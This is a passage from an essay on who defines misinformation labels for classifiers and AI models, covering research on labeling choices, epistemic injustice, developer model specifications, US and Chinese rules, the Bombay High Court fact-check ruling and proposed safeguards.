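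The team obtained the verdicts from a Google service, partly because it was easily available and partly because other researchers used it, which made results comparable. The service includes only publishers that meet Google's standards, so those standards helped define falsehood for the program.

The team then trained a model to sort the verdicts into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", and discarded the last group. "Half true" counted as misinformation. They kept only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. This made the labels cleaner but removed disagreements that might have shown that a claim was contested. About 95% of the remaining claims were labeled "misinformation". The team considered balancing the collection with articles from trusted news outlets but decided against it. This would have meant choosing whom to trust, and the program might have learned to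 tell news articles from fact-checked claims instead of true from false.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that no misinformation classifier can be impartial, because developers could reasonably have made different choices at each step and obtained different results. They don't mean every choice is equally good. Leaving out claims rated "Half true", for example, would have been better than counting them as misinformation. They also say they are not attacking expertise.

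Yee, in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, asks whether the people who supply the labels have a legitimate concept of misinformation. He finds that researchers write mostly about training and testing their classifiers and hardly at all about whose judgments they start from. In his examples, one team used a list of low-credibility websites compiled by journalists and researchers, and another paid online workers to rate the credibility of rumours about the 2010 earthquake in Chile. A study of climate change denial relied on volunteers who produced material for the website Skeptical Science. A Chinese team detecting fake images took some of its labels from Xinhua, the state news agency.

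Researchers could not detect a problem with any of these choices from a program's accuracy, because they measure accuracy by comparing the program's output with the labels. A program that perfectly reproduced Xinhua's judgments would score 100%, even if some of those judgments were wrong.

Yee argues that falsehood is only part of what people mean by misinformation. He cites a survey of 4,407 people in Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States, in which 69% described it as information intentionally designed to mislead. Just under half counted exaggerated conclusions as misinformation, and a similar share counted an incomplete picture. Yee concludes that judgments of misinformation depend on a community's values and on what it wants from information. He therefore wants a much wider range of people to help label misinformation.

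This is convincing for misleading omissions, because what an article should include depends partly on what its readers need to know. It is less convincing for plain factual claims. Yee argues that someone who greatly fears a rare side effect could consistently hold that "COVID-19 vaccines are ineffective". But that fear is a reason to say that the vaccine isn't worth the risk to them, and it has no bearing on whether the vaccine prevents severe illness.

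### Communities that others do not believe

Yee also argues that journalists and academics are not always the best judges of information about the lives of underprivileged people. The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the best-known account of this problem in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In what she calls testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

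A defence against misinformation can have a similar effect even when no hearer is prejudiced. For example, a credibility score based on years of activity would discount a small community's new fact-checkers, even on local events. This may not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense, which involves prejudice, but the fact-checkers still lose credibility for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

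Fricker's second kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group had little part in creating the concepts that everyone uses. One of her examples is a woman whose boss molested her before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Labels can have similar gaps. BorderLines asks models to choose whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. Many Crimean Tatars, whose people Stalin deported from the peninsula in 1944, would add that it is their homeland whichever state it belongs to, but the answer choices don't include this.

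Fricker asks hearers to notice their own prejudice and restore the credibility that it removed, not to believe everyone who has suffered prejudice. For a developer, this would mean checking a report from a little-known source as carefully as one from a famous newspaper.

Deferring to a community's own account can go badly wrong, because the people who speak for the community may have silenced its other members. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the leaders who negotiate group rights for a minority are often its older men, and that a government that defers to them can leave girls and women worse off. The Croatian Wikipedia's administrators similarly silenced other editors by blocking them.

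Fricker's argument and Okin's are compatible if developers treat members of a community as witnesses rather than as a single authority. A developer can ask whether people who disagree with the usual account can safely say so, and whether exiles tell a different story from those who stayed. Testimony that puts the speaker at risk deserves particular attention, because people seldom take such risks to repeat a convenient falsehood. But exiles can also be mistaken, and some have political aims.

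### What developers have written down

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. It announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

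OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which companies that build products on its models can give instructions. Users can give instructions within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Top-level instructions still come only from the Spec, and nobody else can override them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but it still makes the final decisions about its own rules.

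Versions of the Spec from 2025 asked models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. This resembles Wikipedia's neutrality rule, but does not specify who decides which sources are reliable. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question. To apply such guidance, a model needs a way to identify false premises.

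OpenAI has also asked the public. It had a model rank possible answers according to the Spec and compared the rankings with people's own preferences. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. It acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. An average can also hide a community that disagrees. If a fifth of the participants had rejected every ranking and everyone else had accepted them all, the result would still have been 80%. OpenAI did revise parts of the Spec in September 2025 in response to public input.

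Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more weight to the model's own judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes, with confidence that matches the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A model following this rule would therefore not automatically treat any government agency as a reference source. It would have kept relying on the studies after the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism.

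Evans and colleagues' objection to honesty standards applies here. If Anthropic trained Claude on a mislabelled claim and Claude came to believe it, Claude could repeat the falsehood and still meet the requirement to be sincere. The requirement to follow the evidence helps only if Claude can still recognise good evidence after training.

The constitution also allows for more specific guidelines, which may cover how to weigh search results by reliability. Anthropic says it may use some guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. Guidance on which search results to trust would work much like a list of approved sources, and users could not check it if it were unpublished. Anthropic does recognise the scale of its influence, and it wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant. It also warns against nudging very many people towards the same views.

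Neither company answers to an outside body when it changes these rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic needs to be able to amend the constitution easily at this stage, but objects that it doesn't specify who must approve changes.

### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

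The White House budget office issued guidance that December telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions. Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and does not include an official list of correct answers.

The first principle would suit almost any reference work. The second is harder to apply because the order's examples of dogma all come from one side, and the agency that buys the model judges whether the supplier has complied. A company that sells the same model to everyone might change the model's answers for all users to keep its government contracts.

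China's rules go much further. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers serving the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The same article that prohibits false and harmful information also prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, so a true statement can break the rules if it is politically unacceptable.

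A Chinese standards committee turned these rules into tests in 2024, and the tests later became the basis of a national standard. Developers must sample each source of training text and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Unlike the immunization experiments, this design also detects a model that rejects too much. But the state's list of prohibited content determines which questions go in which set, so a model can pass by refusing to discuss things that really happened.

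### The Bombay ruling

The difference between a government's knowledge and its authority is unusually clear in an Indian case. In April 2023, India amended its internet rules to let the central government create a fact-checking unit for claims about its own business. Platforms that kept hosting posts the unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading" risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users wrote. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

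The government's best argument was that it knows its own affairs better than anyone. If a rumour spreads that a ministry is about to abolish a pension, the ministry can say whether it plans to. The two judges who heard the case disagreed in January 2024. One of them, Neela Gokhale, would have upheld the rule. She did not accept that members of the unit would be biased merely because the government had appointed them.

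A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024, and the court struck the rule down as unconstitutional. He held that the rule was too vague because it did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". He also held that the state has no duty to keep citizens from receiving information that its own unit has identified as false. The rule also treated publishers unequally, since a newspaper could print a statement that a website might have to remove.

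The court objected to giving the Indian government's corrections legal force against people who disagree. The ruling didn't depend on showing that officials get their facts wrong, and it didn't stop the government from publishing corrections, which its press office had done since 2019. A developer could still use those corrections as evidence of what a ministry has decided, and compare them with other sources. The court's reasons concern the Indian constitution and what people post online, so they don't directly restrict rules for AI models. Courts elsewhere may take a different view. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false, and Yee cites it as arguably giving the government too much power over journalists and activists.

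### Safeguards

If nobody has a perfect claim to authority, people's ability to see a developer's decisions and get mistakes corrected matters more. The evidence for the safeguards below comes mostly from other settings, such as social media and Wikipedia, because nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on the labels used to train a language model.

The simplest step is to publish the sources of the labels, with dates. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues note that a developer's early choices are hard to audit later unless somebody has explained them. Because State Media Monitor publishes its ratings every year, researchers could check that the reclassification of Voice of America did not explain their main trend. However, publishing a blocklist lets propagandists see when they need a new web address. A developer could limit this problem by publishing the criteria and reasons immediately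 and the full list after a delay.

Appeals can work when somebody notices the mistake. Facebook's system once labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and the company corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship. Most people would have less influence than a news outlet. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues observe that platforms treat a low error rate as acceptable and leave the people they wrongly flag to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives social media users a right to challenge moderation decisions, but someone whose page a developer leaves out of the training text will probably never find out. Developers could at least let website owners check whether their site is on a blocklist, and assign appeals to someone other than the person who added it.

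Labels also need expiry dates. Through most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed as a conspiracy theory the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. After calls for a proper investigation grew in 2021, the fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew an earlier verdict and described the claim as "widely disputed". A dataset copied before then would still contain the old label. A label based on a ministry's denial of a planned tax might need checking again after six months, while one about the age of the Earth hardly needs an expiry date. Expiry works best for blocklists, retrieval and warnings, which a developer can change immediately. It helps less with fine-tuning, because retraining a model on the truth can leave errors behind.

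Reviewers who know the language and the country can catch mistakes that a translated list would miss. Yee describes a study in which programs trained to recognise unreliable news in one country did worse on another country's news, even when both countries were English-speaking. But a single reviewer for each language would have too much power. A developer could instead appoint several reviewers who disagree with each other, as the Serbian Wikipedia divides control among people with different politics. The reviewers should have fixed terms, and some should live outside the country concerned.

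These safeguards can conflict. Publishing reviewers' names would make them more accountable, but a reviewer in Russia who labelled an official statement about the war false could go to prison. Where reviewers face such risks, a developer would do better to keep their names private and publish the reasons for each label and how it chose the reviewers.
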